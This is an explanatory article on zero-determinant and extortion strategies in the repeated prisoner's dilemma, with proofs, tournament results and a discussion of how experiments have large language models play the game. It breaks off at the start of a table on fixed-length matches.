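# Can a forgiving language model be extorted? Zero-determinant strategies in repeated games

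## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model plays it

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, but if both do, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the repeated version, the same two players meet over many rounds, so each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Researchers have used it since the 1950s as a simple model of cooperation between parties who cannot make a binding agreement. The physicists Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' scores, including a lopsided one, whatever the other player does. They called a rule that does this a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy. An extortioner is a player who uses a ZD strategy to secure a fixed multiple of the gains of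 the other player, called the responder.

Researchers now also have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of these models return to cooperating soon after the other player defects, which makes them look easy to extort. Whether they are depends on what counts as extortion and on details of how the experimenter connects the model to the game.

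### One round

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 for each | S = 0 for you, T = 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | T = 5 for you, S = 0 for the other | P = 1 for each |

The letters stand for temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and "sucker" (S). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 points and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by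 changing alone.

Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With the usual numbers, turn-taking earns an average of 2.5 points per round, while steady cooperation earns 3. This cooperative payoff of 3 is the benchmark for whether exploiting another player was worthwhile.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the dilemma with a trade of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than not trade at all.

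### What another round changes

Repetition alone is not enough to make cooperation rational. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Defecting is the better move in round ten because nothing follows it. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine cannot earn cooperation in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. People mostly ignore it until the last few rounds, and language models may ignore it even more. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models from four companies that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last.

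The argument loses its starting point when nobody knows which round is the last. The standard device is a fixed chance, call it δ, that another round follows. Take an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.7 the totals are 10 and about 7.3; at δ = 0.99 they are 300 and 104. (Pal and colleagues state the chance that the game *ends*, so their 0.01 is a δ of 0.99.)

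A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, and the folk theorem shows that equilibria exist with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all. Much of the theory covers the limiting case of an endless game and compares average scores per round. A player's surplus is their average score per round minus P, the 1 point each player gets per round of mutual defection.

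### Strategies as five numbers

Many well-known strategies look back only one round. Such a memory-one strategy needs a probability of cooperating in the opening round and four more probabilities, one for each outcome of the round before:

(p₀; p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD)

The player's own move comes first in each subscript, so p_CD is the probability that the player cooperates after it cooperated and the other defected. If all four later probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the opening move has no effect on the averages in an endless game. When those probabilities are all 0 or 1, the opening move can affect the averages a great deal.

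Pal and colleagues list the seven strategies below in this notation. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows the long-run average per round when the opponent never cooperates.

| Strategy | Five numbers | Own score and opponent's score against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 and 5 |
| Always defect | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 |
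| Generous tit-for-tat | (1; 1, q, 1, q) | 1 − q and 1 + 4q |
| Grim trigger | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 and 3 |
| Forgiver | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 and 3 |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger is the unforgiving opponent from the calculation above. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, so it cooperates again after a round of mutual defection.

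Forgiver, a strategy from Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), defects only after being exploited. Their paper, *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which players take turns. They found that Forgiver does well when players sometimes make mistakes, because two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection within three rounds. But a constant defector exploits it every second round. In the simultaneous game, the defector collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, which equals the payoff for mutual cooperation.

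Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fraction q of defections, and it is too generous when q is above 1/3. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 points in one round and an average of 3q in the next. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, so alternating pays better when (5 + 3q)/2 is greater than 3, which means q is above 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 per cent as the generous rate for these payoffs, although the general formula printed with it also gives 1/3.

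"Forgiveness" here means cooperating after the opponent has defected, which covers both p_CD and p_DD. Forgiver has a p_CD of 0 and a p_DD of 1, so a study that measured only p_CD would classify it as unforgiving. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, instead use the word to mean returning to cooperation after a round in which one defected and the opponent cooperated. Tit-for-tat is forgiving in their sense but has a p_CD of 0. Researchers who report how forgiving a model is should therefore say which definition they use.

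### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. An ordinary call through a programming interface carries over nothing from the previous call, so a script has to run the game. Before each round, the script assembles a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and a log of some or all earlier rounds. It sends the prompt to the model, reads a move from the reply, gets the other player's move, awards the points and adds the round to the log. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the game, so any change in its play comes from the changing text in the prompt or from chance in how the model produces its reply.

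The log is thus the player's whole memory, and the experimenter chooses its length. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues included only the last round. Their prompt called the two moves L and R, described "an interaction with another agent" over "several rounds", and required a single character as the answer. They put each of five situations (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round) to each model 50 times, and the counts give the five numbers directly. A model given only one past round is necessarily a memory-one player, but a model given a longer log may also respond to earlier rounds. Its rate of cooperation after being exploited is then an average over many different histories, and may not describe any rule that the model follows.

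A longer log of past rounds can sharply reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a stated 99 per cent chance of another round, and varied the log from 0 to 80 past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time with a log of two rounds and 20.6 per cent with a log of 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated consistently. Across their set of games, replacing the real log with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the lost cooperation. So the content of the log matters as well as its length, and a hostile opponent supplies half of that content through its own moves.

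The wording of the prompt matters at least as much. With no stated goal beyond a line about total points, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50 trials after a round of mutual cooperation. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", it cooperated in none. Some set-ups already include a similar instruction. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to choose only so as to maximise total points, and calls the moves Blue and Yellow to keep it from recognising the game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which presents the log as a series of chat messages, the experimenters piloted several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent play. That is sensible, but it means the results are for a model with one chosen prompt.

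Experimenters also differ in what they tell the model about when the game will end. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives the round number and the total, as in "round 1 of 10", which is the information that backward induction needs. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the model is told there is a 70 per cent chance of another round, sees up to 30 past rounds and may send its opponent a short message before each move. The prompt also says that players sometimes act by accident, which gives a model a reason to overlook a defection.

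Even the way a script handles unreadable replies can bias a result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the script records a defection if it cannot find a valid move after one retry, so a model that formats its answers badly will look less cooperative than it is.

### Three things "extorted" can mean

Suppose a model has played a hundred rounds against a hostile program and ended with the lower score. Someone might call that extortion on any of three grounds, and some of them can hold when others don't.

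One is an unequal split, in which the opponent ends up with the larger share. Press and Dyson measure the split by the extortion factor, χ, which is the ratio of the extortioner's surplus to the responder's. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.2, the surpluses are 0.6 and 0.2, and χ is 3. The extortioner has won by a wide margin, but it has earned just over half of the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation would have brought.

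A tougher standard for exploitation requires the opponent to average more than 3, the cooperative payoff, and so do better than it would by cooperating. Strategies that prevent this are called partner strategies. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a partner strategy as one that cooperates fully with a copy of itself and holds any opponent who strays from cooperation below the cooperative payoff. Other definitions, including the one that Pal and colleagues use, let the opponent match that payoff but not exceed it. An opponent can fall short of this standard even when the split is very unequal. For example, a constant defector averages 3 to Forgiver's 0.5 in the long run, but gains nothing over cooperating.

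The last meaning is learned compliance, which gives Press and Dyson's paper its title. They imagine an "evolutionary" player that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score without considering what the opponent is trying to do. Against a fixed extortioner, every change that helps this player helps the extortioner more, and the player's best reply is to cooperate fully. With χ = 3, the extortioner then averages about 3.73 and the player about 1.91. Learned compliance means cooperating more *because* it raises one's own score. A language model with fixed weights could do this within a game only by picking up the pattern from its log. A model that cooperates in every round does not show learned compliance, even if its score is low.

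In the simplest case of exploitation, one player always cooperates and the other always defects, so they score 0 and 5 in every round. This requires no learning and none of Press and Dyson's mathematics. The split is as unequal as the game allows, and the defector earns 2 points more per round than it would by cooperating. But the victim has no incentive to cooperate, since it could raise its own score from 0 to 1 by defecting. A model that forgave everything would be in the victim's position, and the highest-scoring strategy against it would be to always defect. Extortion is useful against a player that would stop cooperating under such treatment, because it leaves that player with something to lose.

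## Theory: how one player can fix the relation between both scores

Press and Dyson discovered that a player can choose the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy so that the two players' long-run average scores always lie on a fixed straight line. The opponent can still choose where on that line the averages fall. Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but a shorter one needs only addition and subtraction of probabilities.

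### The short proof

The whole theorem depends on the fact that, over a long game, the number of times a player switches from cooperating to defecting never differs by more than one from the number of times it switches back. This is because a player can't switch away from cooperation twice without switching back in between.

To write it down, take any round and let v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD be the probabilities of the four outcomes, with the player's own move first. The player cooperates in this round with probability v_CC + v_CD. It cooperates in the next round with probability p_CC·v_CC + p_CD·v_CD + p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change from one round to the next:

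change = (p_CC − 1)·v_CC + (p_CD − 1)·v_CD + p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD

Now add up the changes over N rounds. The intermediate terms cancel in pairs, which leaves the player's chance of cooperating at the end minus its chance at the start. That difference lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts, so dividing it by N gives something that shrinks to zero. In the long run, then,

(p_CC − 1)·V_CC + (p_CD − 1)·V_CD + p_DC·V_DC + p_DD·V_DD = 0

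where each V is the average share of rounds with that outcome. The opponent influences the shares but cannot break the equation. Nothing in the argument requires the opponent to have a short memory or even a fixed strategy.

Game theorists often call this equation Akin's lemma, after the mathematician Ethan Akin. But in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) credits the proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. They in turn say they followed an argument from Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal pay for all prisoners*, so the main tool was in print fifteen years before Press and Dyson's paper.

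The shares V might never settle to fixed values. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) gives the example of an opponent who faces tit-for-tat and alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each much longer than the last. The averages then keep swinging back and forth. Ueda shows that the relation between the scores still holds, because the running total stays within a fixed bound throughout the game. For tit-for-tat, the expected gap between the two players' total scores never exceeds 5 points, the gap created by being exploited once.

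### From outcomes to scores

The lemma is about how often things happen, and scores are also averages over what happens. Write x for the player's long-run average score and y for the opponent's. Suppose the player chooses its probabilities so that, in each of the four outcomes, the coefficient in the lemma equals

a × (own payoff) + b × (opponent's payoff) + c

for some constants a, b and c. The left side of the lemma then becomes a·x + b·y + c, and the lemma makes it zero. That is the linear relation. The player has four equations to satisfy, one per outcome, and the only real obstacle is that all four solutions must be probabilities between 0 and 1.

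### The determinant

Press and Dyson reached the same relation by another road. If both players use memory-one strategies, the outcome of each round depends only on the outcome before it, which makes the game a Markov chain with a 4 × 4 table M of transition probabilities. The long-run shares are the ones that M leaves unchanged. Press and Dyson applied Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, to M minus the identity matrix. For any list f of four numbers, one per outcome, they found that the long-run average of f is proportional to the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix with a peculiar structure:

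- its second column is (p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD), which only the player controls;
- its third column contains only the opponent's probabilities;
- its fourth column is f.

A determinant is zero whenever two columns are proportional. If f is a combination of the two players' payoffs and the player makes the second column match f, the determinant is zero whatever the opponent puts in the third column. This is why these strategies are called "zero-determinant". The second column contains the same four coefficients that appear in the short proof.

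Press discovered the phenomenon by accident. He recalled in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012, on the website Edge) that a program he had written to search for stable strategies kept crashing. The program assumed that each player's strategy affects that player's own score, and the crashes all lay on a plane in the space of strategies where this assumption was false. He showed this to Dyson, who emailed back the general equations a day later.

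The determinant proof has a gap. To turn "proportional to" into an actual score, Press and Dyson divide by a second determinant, which can also be zero. Kevin O'Bryant pointed this out in August 2012 in the comments under a blog post by the mathematician Mike Shulman. In reply, Shulman worked out that it happens when tit-for-tat meets tit-for-tat. Two such players can cooperate for ever, defect for ever or alternate, depending on their opening moves, so the game has no single set of long-run shares. Their scores are equal in all of these cases, as the relation requires. Shulman wondered whether some other pairing might produce a real failure. The short proof rules that out because it never divides by a quantity that could be zero.

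### The extortion formula

An extortioner wants its surplus to be χ times the responder's. With P = 1, that is x − 1 = χ(y − 1). Following the recipe above, it sets each coefficient equal to

φ × [(own payoff − 1) − χ × (responder's payoff − 1)]

where φ is a positive scaling factor. The rest is substitution.

| Last outcome (extortioner's move first) | Own payoff − 1 | Responder's payoff − 1 | Resulting probability of cooperating |
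|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | p_CC = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) |
| CD | −1 | 4 | p_CD = 1 − φ(4χ + 1) |
| DC | 4 | −1 | p_DC = φ(χ + 4) |
| DD | 0 | 0 | p_DD = 0 |

Neither player has any surplus after mutual defection, so the bracket in the last row is zero and the extortioner always defects in the next round. This is true of all extortioners, so once both players are defecting, only the responder can restart cooperation.

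These must all be probabilities, which limits φ. The tightest condition is that p_CD cannot be negative, so φ can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). It must also be greater than zero, because with φ = 0 the strategy would be (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its opening move forever and enforces no relation between the scores.

Changing φ within its range does not change the enforced relation. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ a convergence factor because it affects how fast the averages approach the line. The short proof shows that, over any number of rounds, the expected total of (own payoff − 1) − χ(responder's payoff − 1) stays within 1/φ points of zero.

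Press and Dyson's example has χ = 3. The largest possible φ is then 1/13, and they take the midpoint of the range, 1/26. The formulas give

p_CC = 1 − 4/26 = 11/13, p_CD = 1 − 13/26 = 1/2, p_DC = 7/26, p_DD = 0

The extortioner cooperates about 85 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, half the time after being exploited, and about a quarter of the time after exploiting the responder. An observer might well mistake it for an erratic but fairly friendly player.

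If the responder always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Let m be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run, m satisfies m = (11/13)m + (7/26)(1 − m), which gives m = 7/11. The responder earns 3 points when the extortioner cooperates and nothing otherwise, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the remaining 4/11, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses are 10/11 and 30/11 respectively, a ratio of 1 to 3.

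The relation also holds for less cooperative responders. A responder who flips a coin every round averages about 1.52 against this extortioner's 2.56, so the surpluses are 0.52 and 1.56. If the responder always defects, both players get 1 and both surpluses are zero, which satisfies the relation for any χ.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, rearrange the formula to test whether a given memory-one strategy is extortionate. At the usual payoffs, an extortionate strategy must have p_DD = 0, p_CD + p_DC < 1, and p_CC = [1 + 2(p_CD + p_DC)]/3. The example passes because p_CD + p_DC is 1/2 + 7/26 = 10/13, which gives the required p_CC of 11/13. A player who cooperates a quarter of the time whatever happened in the previous round fails, because p_DD is 1/4. The conditions are exact, so a small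 change to one probability can stop a strategy from meeting the definition.

### Why greed has a price

If we plot the extortioner's average score on the horizontal axis and the responder's on the vertical, every possible pair of averages lies in a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5), the payoffs of the four outcomes. The extortioner keeps the two averages on a line that starts at (1, 1) and slopes upwards. Both scores rise along this line until it meets the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0), where the responder always cooperates. Full cooperation is therefore the responder's best reply.

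A larger χ makes the line flatter, so it meets the edge nearer to (5, 0). A responder who always cooperates gets a surplus of 10/(3χ + 2), and the extortioner gets χ times that.

| χ | Share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's score | Responder's score | Responder's gain over always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
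| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Limit of very large χ | 33% | 4.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Raising χ from 3 to 10 earns the extortioner at most another 0.4 points a round and removes about two thirds of what the responder could gain by cooperating. In the limit of large χ, the extortioner can earn 4.33 points a round only if the responder cooperates, but the responder gains nothing by doing so.

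The incentive to take a first step toward cooperation also shrinks as χ rises. If both players have settled into mutual defection and the responder cooperates once before defecting again, it loses 1 point in that round. The extortioner may then cooperate for some rounds, in each of which the responder gets 5 points instead of 1. The expected number of such rounds is p_DC/(1 − p_CD), which is (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1). At χ = 3 this is 7/13 of a round, which adds about 2.15 points, for a net gain of 1.15. At χ = 10 the net gain is only 0.37. Press and Dyson obtain the same quantity, 15/(4χ + 1), as the slope of the responder's score at the point where it always defects. A responder that learns from a noisy record of its own scores could easily miss so small a gain, but whether real responders comply is a separate question.

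### Other relations a player can enforce

Extortion is one way to choose the line. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes ZD strategies by two numbers. The slope, 1/χ, is how much the opponent's score rises when the player's own score rises by a point. The baseline is the score at the point on the line where both players earn the same, which is also what a strategy earns against a copy of itself. Extortioners have the lowest baseline, 1, so two extortioners who meet earn only the payoff of mutual defection.

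If each player demands three times the other's surplus, both demands hold at once because both surpluses are zero. Ueda and Tanaka (2020) prove more generally, in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, that players using ZD strategies can never enforce contradictory relations.

A player who makes the line flat fixes the opponent's average score at some value r, whatever the opponent does. Boerlijst and colleagues had already found these strategies, now known as equalizers, in 1997. The player sets each coefficient equal to k × (r − opponent's payoff), with k positive. The first probability, p_CC = 1 + k(r − 3), can't exceed 1, so r is at most 3. The last, p_DD = k(r − 1), can't be negative, so r is at least 1. The player can choose any r within these limits, which are P and R.

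Ueda works through the case r = 2, which gives the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Against an opponent who always cooperates, the player cooperates two thirds of the time, so the opponent averages 2 and the player about 3.67. Against one who always defects, the player cooperates a quarter of the time, so the opponent averages 5/4 + 3/4, which is also 2, and the player 0.75. An equalizer's own score therefore depends entirely on the choices of an opponent who averages the same whatever they choose.

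**Setting one's own score.** No player can fix their own score at a value r. The coefficients would have to be k × (own payoff − r). If k is positive, r must be at least 3 to keep p_CC at or below 1, but at most 1 to keep p_DD at or above 0. If k is negative, the condition on p_CD requires r to be at most 0, and the condition on p_DC requires it to be at least 5. This leaves only k = 0, which is again the strategy that repeats its opening move for ever.

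In Press and Dyson's Edge discussion, Press drew a hopeful conclusion from these two facts. If both players know about equalizers, they can agree to set each other's score at 3. A player who breaks the agreement gains nothing, and the other can penalize the offender by lowering their score for a while.

**Tit-for-tat.** Setting χ = 1 in the extortion formula makes the two scores equal, and the largest allowed φ, 1/5, gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. Smaller values of φ also make the scores equal, but less abruptly. For example, φ = 1/10 gives (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The equal scores can be low, as when two tit-for-tat players both open with defection and stay at 1.

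**Generosity.** Raising the baseline from 1 to 3 turns the demand upside down. The player now enforces 3 − x = χ(3 − y), so that it bears χ times the opponent's *shortfall* from the cooperative payoff. Substituting as before, and taking the largest φ, gives

p_CC = 1, p_CD = (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), p_DC = 1, p_DD = 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2)

With χ = 2 this is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). It resembles generous tit-for-tat, except that it forgives more readily after mutual defection than after being exploited. Against a constant defector it averages 0.78 and the defector 1.89. The defector outscores the player but would have earned 3 by cooperating. Since the player's shortfall from 3 is always at least as large as the opponent's, and the two players can't both average more than 3, the opponent can't get above 3. These generous strategies are therefore partner strategies if they open with cooperation. Akin calls them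 "compliers", a term unrelated to a responder's compliance with extortion.

The same four examples behave as follows against the two simplest opponents.

| Strategy | Against constant cooperation (own score, opponent's) | Against constant defection (own score, opponent's) |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Equalizer at 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 3, 3 | 0.78, 1.89 |

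The generous strategy is the only one of the four that forgives after both kinds of defection, yet a player who always defects against it scores no higher than they would by cooperating. A strategy can therefore forgive and still be hard to exploit, provided it forgives at the right rate.

### Shulman's objection to the publicity

The result caused much excitement. On Edge, the writer William Poundstone recalled the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which tit-for-tat collected the most points. People had concluded that one should be neither too clever nor unfair. Poundstone wrote that Press and Dyson "have shown that cleverness and unfairness triumph after all".

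Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the mathematics astounding but thought this reading of it was wrong. Tit-for-tat never beats an individual opponent. It does well in tournaments because they rank players by total points, and it scores highly in its many games with other cooperative players. An extortioner is instead designed to outscore whomever it is playing. It doesn't get the better of tit-for-tat either, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another until both players are stuck defecting. By calculation, tit-for-tat and the χ = 3 extortioner reach that point an average of only nine or ten rounds after a round of mutual cooperation.

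Shulman's early evidence came from a tournament run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. An extortioner with χ = 2 won the second most matches, behind constant defection, but came second to last in points, ahead of only constant defection. A generous ZD strategy scored the most points, about one per cent more than generous tit-for-tat. Shulman warned that one tournament was not conclusive, and with about twenty entrants, the choice of strategies could easily have determined the ranking.

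Knight and colleagues later ran the comparison with 204 strategies, at the usual payoffs.

| Rank by points | Strategy | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An evolved strategy with a longer memory | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| 31 | Generous ZD, χ = 2 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| 200 | Extortion, χ = 2 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
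| 201 | Extortion, χ = 4 | 1.82 | 87% | 70% |
| 202 | Extortion, χ = 3 | 1.81 | 86% | 69% |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Shulman's main point holds up very well here. The extortioners won about six matches in seven but still finished almost at the bottom, barely ahead of a strategy that always defects. In most of the matches they won, both players must have earned 1 point per round for long stretches.

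His picture of tit-for-tat as almost always winning such tournaments holds up less well, since it came only 69th. Its rank seems to depend heavily on who else is playing. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), researchers got the surviving Fortran programs from the 1980s running again, and tit-for-tat did come first against that original field, according to the announcement *A new preprint* (2025). In the larger tournament, extorting everybody failed, but Knight and colleagues found that the top scorers, which cooperated with one another, behaved extortionately towards weak opponents.

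Evolution is a further test, because successful strategies spread and then have to play against copies of themselves. In the models, defection wins only in tiny populations, where being ahead of one's few rivals matters more than earning a lot. Dyson, replying to Stewart and Plotkin on Edge, concluded that defection wins, but he measured evolutionary success by matches won. In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortion lost its advantage once a population had more than about ten members. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started populations of 100 with extortioners and let players copy successful strategies. When only ZD strategies were available, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. With all memory-one strategies available, they spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies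 as expected by chance, except when the population was very small.

Press and Dyson's original account holds under evolution in one setting. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them as two separate populations, so that extortioners never met each other. When both populations evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they first gained by defecting, but the hosts eventually took up extortion and the symbionts adapted by cooperating. The hosts, which were slower to change, ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

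## Theory: what the proof assumes about memory, game length and noise

Press and Dyson derive their result for two players who each remember only the previous round, but a better memory would not let the responder escape. A language model could read the log of the whole match and change its strategy every round, and the long-run average payoffs would still lie on the extortioner's line. The proof does assume that the extortioner sticks to one rule and carries it out reliably, and that the match is long enough.

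### Why a longer memory does not help

Suppose a responder cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation unless the extortioner has exploited it three times in the last ten rounds, and that over a long match it cooperates after 80 per cent of the rounds of mutual cooperation. The extortioner's next move depends only on the last outcome, so given that outcome, it is independent of the older events that determine whether the responder cooperates. A responder that remembered only the last round would therefore produce the same mix of outcomes if it cooperated with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation and matched the first responder's average cooperation rate after each of the other three outcomes.

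Press and Dyson prove in an appendix that for every responder with a longer memory, there is a memory-one responder that yields the same scores against the extortioner. They write that, from the extortioner's side, the longer history is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator".

A second appendix deals with a responder that changes its probabilities from round to round to try to keep the game from reaching a steady state. The proof again replaces the responder with an averaged player, which responds to each of the four outcomes with the mean of the probabilities that the responder used in the rounds following that outcome. The game's transition probabilities depend linearly on the responder's probabilities, so the averaged player would produce the same long-run shares of outcomes.

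The short proof, which adds up the changes in the extortioner's probability of cooperating, doesn't use the responder's strategy, so it needs no stand-in. Ueda credits Akin with extending the result to responders with any memory. By the same argument, even a responder who saw the extortioner's move before choosing its own, or who had read the extortioner's code, would stay on the line. It could leave the line only if it knew the result of the extortioner's next random draw in advance. An experimenter who reuses one random seed for every match and shows the model logs of earlier matches might let it predict those draws.

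Press and Dyson conclude that the player with the shorter memory determines what kind of game both are playing. This is true of a single match against a fixed opponent, but the memory-one strategy that gives the same average scores as a longer-memory one depends on the opponent. A player with a long memory may be equivalent to one memory-one strategy against an extortioner and to a quite different one against tit-for-tat. Memory lets a player treat different opponents differently, which can raise its score in a tournament, though perhaps not by much. In the tournament of 204 strategies that Knight and colleagues ran, the longer-memory winner averaged 2.94 points per round, and a trained memory-one strategy came fourth with 2.91.

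### What has to stay fixed

The extortioner's four probabilities must stay fixed during the match. If it raises χ from 2 to 4 halfway through, the average payoffs in each half follow a different line, and the averages over the whole match need not lie on either. Press and Dyson advise adjusting demands slowly, because the extortioner can only learn how the responder behaves by averaging over many rounds.

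Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that a longer memory does not give an extortioner more control. Their explanation of how enforcement works also shows why one round of memory is enough.

For χ = 3, the balance of a round is (extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (responder's payoff − 1). The extortioner wants this to average zero. Mutual cooperation gives 2 − 6 = −4, which means the extortioner has received too little. The balance is −13 if only the extortioner cooperates, +7 if only the responder cooperates, and 0 if both defect. To set its probability of cooperating in the next round, the extortioner starts from 1 if it has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, and adds φ times the balance. With φ = 1/26, this produces the four probabilities in Press and Dyson's example. Because each round's balance adjusts the next round's probability,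 the extortioner doesn't need to keep a record of earlier balances.

Dimou and McAvoy show that a player can enforce a relation exactly when it has one option that never makes the balance positive and another that never makes it negative, whatever the opponent does. Here, cooperating makes the balance −4 or −13, and defecting makes it +7 or 0, depending on the opponent's move. In other games, an option may be a random mix of moves. They also prove that if any strategy, however complex, can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only the opponent's last move and the probabilities the player used to choose its own last move.

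Their result holds against every opponent, including one that learns during the match, but it constrains only the relation between the two expected scores. A learning model can't change that relation, but it can still keep both scores at the lowest values the relation allows.

The relation also covers only payoffs that the extortioner can work out from the moves. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies a game in which a player's payoff falls whenever their move differs from an inner "thought" that the opponent can't see. ZD strategies do not exist in that game, although a player can sometimes keep a combination of the two scores above or below a chosen value. The problem doesn't arise when the payoffs are just the points an experimenter counts.

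### Matches of a fixed length

The theorem is about endless games, and experiments stop after 10 or 100 rounds. Over T rounds, the short proof gives an exact equation for the expected total of the balances:

expected total balance = (1/φ) × (chance of cooperating in round T + 1 − chance of cooperating in round 1)

Both probabilities are the extortioner's, and round T + 1 is the round that would come next if the match continued. The two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the average balance per round is within 1/(φT) of zero. With φ = 1/26, this limit is 2.6 points at 10 rounds and 0.26 at 100.

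In the equation, the extortioner's opening move also determines who benefits from the error. If it opens with defection, its probability of cooperating in round 1 is zero, so the expected balance can't be negative and it gets at least the share it demands. If it opens with cooperation, it gets at most that share. The table shows the expected scores for χ = 3 and φ = 1/26 when the responder always cooperates.

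| Rounds | Extortioner's opening move | Extortioner's average | Responder's average | Ratio of surpluses |
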